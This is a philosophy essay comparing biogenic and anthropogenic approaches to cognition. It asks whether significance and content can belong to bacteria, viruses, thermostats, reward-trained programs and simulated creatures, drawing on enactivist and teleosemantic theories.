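In *The biogenic approach to cognition*, Pamela Lyon describes two ways of studying cognition. The *anthropogenic* approach takes human cognition as the paradigm and works down to a more general concept. The *biogenic* approach starts from biology and works up, which *The brain is not mental!* describes as asking psychological questions as if they were biological ones. Lyon applies the biogenic approach to bacteria in *The cognitive cell* (2015). She finds parallels with animal cognition both in molecular mechanisms and in what they achieve. This is more direct evidence than Figdor's comparison of flies and people, which relied on a shared mathematical model.

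In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer compare the anthropogenic approach to the dyes biologists use to colour certain structures in a sample. Starting from people makes a few features of cognition stand out, and we then take them to be the essential ones.

But starting from biology can also bias what we notice. In a bacterium, food and survival stand out, while truth and reference are hard to see. Someone who had studied only bacteria might never think to ask whether a signal could be false. Perhaps for this reason, Lyon and Opie (2007) say that a full account of cognition needs both the human and the biological starting points.

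Theorists can use biology as a starting case for studying cognition or as a new standard for it. Thompson and Stapleton call living organisms the paradigm cognitive beings, which is compatible with treating them as a starting case. By contrast, *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* reports a biogenic definition of cognition as an organism's ability to deal with its surroundings in ways that improve its chances of survival. Because this definition applies only to organisms, it excludes any machine that isn't alive, whatever else it can do.

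Kravchenko (2024), in *Linguistic Denotation as an Epistemological Issue*, doubts that we can leave the human standpoint, because people naturally treat themselves as the ultimate point of reference when they describe the world. We do borrow a word from our own lives when we say that bacteria "prefer" sugar. But this is a fact about our descriptions, since sugar fed bacteria long before anyone existed to describe it.

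### A virus, a thermostat and an agent trained by reward

A virus has no metabolism outside a cell. It relies on a host cell to copy its genes and build its shell, so it doesn't produce itself, and it doesn't adjust to its surroundings as a bacterium does. By Thompson and Stapleton's conditions, nothing matters to it. The fact that sunlight can destroy a virus doesn't show that sunlight matters to it, since sunlight can also ruin a sofa.

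On the functional theories, natural selection has given a virus's surface proteins the function of attaching to certain cells, so a protein that attaches to a decoy has failed. There can therefore be a standard of error for a virus even though, on the enactive account, nothing has significance for it.

Zhou uses a simpler "virus" that Terrence Deacon imagined. Its chemical reactions help form a shell, which keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart. Each process maintains the conditions for the other, which Zhou thinks is enough for the simplest kind of interpretation. Thompson (2011) would presumably disagree, because he holds that self-production without adaptivity isn't enough even for life.

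A thermostat regulates temperature, and the metal strip inside it arguably has a very small amount of content. But the thermostat doesn't need the room to be warm. Its owner chose 20 degrees, and it would work just as well at 15. If it had a battery that failed in the cold, keeping the room warm would also keep the thermostat running, so by Zlatev's condition warmth might have a little meaning for it. Thompson and Stapleton could still exclude this thermostat, since its parts don't produce one another.

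*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by giving it a number, called a reward, after it acts, and making highly rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a program learns to steer a simulated bacterium and gets one point for every grain of simulated sugar the bacterium reaches. If the programmer instead gives a point for every grain avoided, the same program will learn to stay away from sugar, and it will be no worse off. A real bacterium altered to swim away from sugar could starve. The reward determines what the program learns to do, but we need a further reason to think that the reward is good for the program, as sugar is for a real bacterium.

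David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that need energy and "die" when they run out, and found that populations survived best when they could both learn and evolve. Zlatev thinks a simulated body is enough for simple meaning, and that such creatures may be closer to having it than most robots are. But Varela thought a simulation could help us understand life, not reproduce it.

The enactive definitions don't clearly settle whether anything matters to the loop in Varela's simulation. Thompson and Stapleton require processes that depend on one another and form a unity "in whatever domain they exist", and the loop might meet that requirement. They also require an autonomous system to exchange matter or energy with its surroundings and to be at risk of running down. The computer that runs the simulation exchanges energy with its surroundings, but not to keep the loop together. That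 seems a good reason to doubt that anything matters to the loop.

### From significance to content

Significance can occur without content. Vitamin C, for example, mattered to sailors with scurvy long before anyone thought about vitamins. The enactive account has so far explained significance but not content.

According to *The Semiosis of "Side Effects" in Genetic Interventions*, the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards an artificial sweetener because it takes the sweetener to stand for food. By Varela's account, the sweetener isn't food, since the bacterium's metabolism can't use it to keep going. To call the swim a mistake, we have to say that some state of the bacterium stood for food when there wasn't any. The fact that real sugar matters to the bacterium doesn't establish that.

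On Millikan's theory, the swim has failed because similar swims fed the bacterium's ancestors, while on the enactive account it has failed because this bacterium needs food now. The enactive account would therefore also apply to a bacterium that came together by chance, like Davidson's Swampman, which would have no ancestors but would need sugar from its first moment. Zhou reports a related argument by García-Valdecasas and Deacon that natural selection explains changes in populations and presupposes organisms that already sustain themselves.

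But we can know that the swim failed without knowing what the bacterium's state meant. It could have meant *food here*, which was false, or *a molecule that fits this receptor is here*, which was true. The frog's pellet raised the same difficulty, and present needs don't resolve it any better than past ones did. Health also comes in degrees, while a statement is normally either true or false.

Enactivists can reply that they never claimed to explain this kind of content. Thompson and Stapleton describe intentionality as a relation to something beyond the system's present state, and don't say that it has to be true or false. Hutto and Myin, who think that content begins with language-like practices, could accept that description. The position is consistent, but it means that a theory of sense-making can't replace a theory of content. For example, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*,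 Froese, Karelin and Ikegami quote a description of glucose as an "object worth pursuing" for a bacterium, but glucose can be worth pursuing without the bacterium classifying it as anything.

### Whether only living things qualify

The obvious argument for restricting significance to living things is that only they keep themselves in existence by regulating what they do. On this argument, significance depends on how a system is organised, and being alive is just the usual way to have that organisation. Thompson and Stapleton more or less accept this. They list human social groups among the candidates for autonomy and say that nothing in principle rules out other ways of achieving it. A robot that found its own energy, rebuilt its own parts and changed its behaviour when it was in danger would be hard to exclude unless we objected to what it was made of, and Putnam's reply about the hardness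 of body parts would apply to that objection.

Someone could argue instead that living things are always at risk. A bacterium has to keep working or it falls apart, while a computer can stay switched off for a year without damage. This is a real difference between organisms and current machines. But some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years, and we would still say that things can be good or bad for a dormant spore.

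It is also doubtful that everything that matters to a system must serve its survival. A hunger striker may care more about a cause than about staying alive. Zlatev would say that such values grow out of bodily ones through imitation and language. This plausibly explains how people come to care about causes, but it leaves open whether a machine could come to care about something in a different way.
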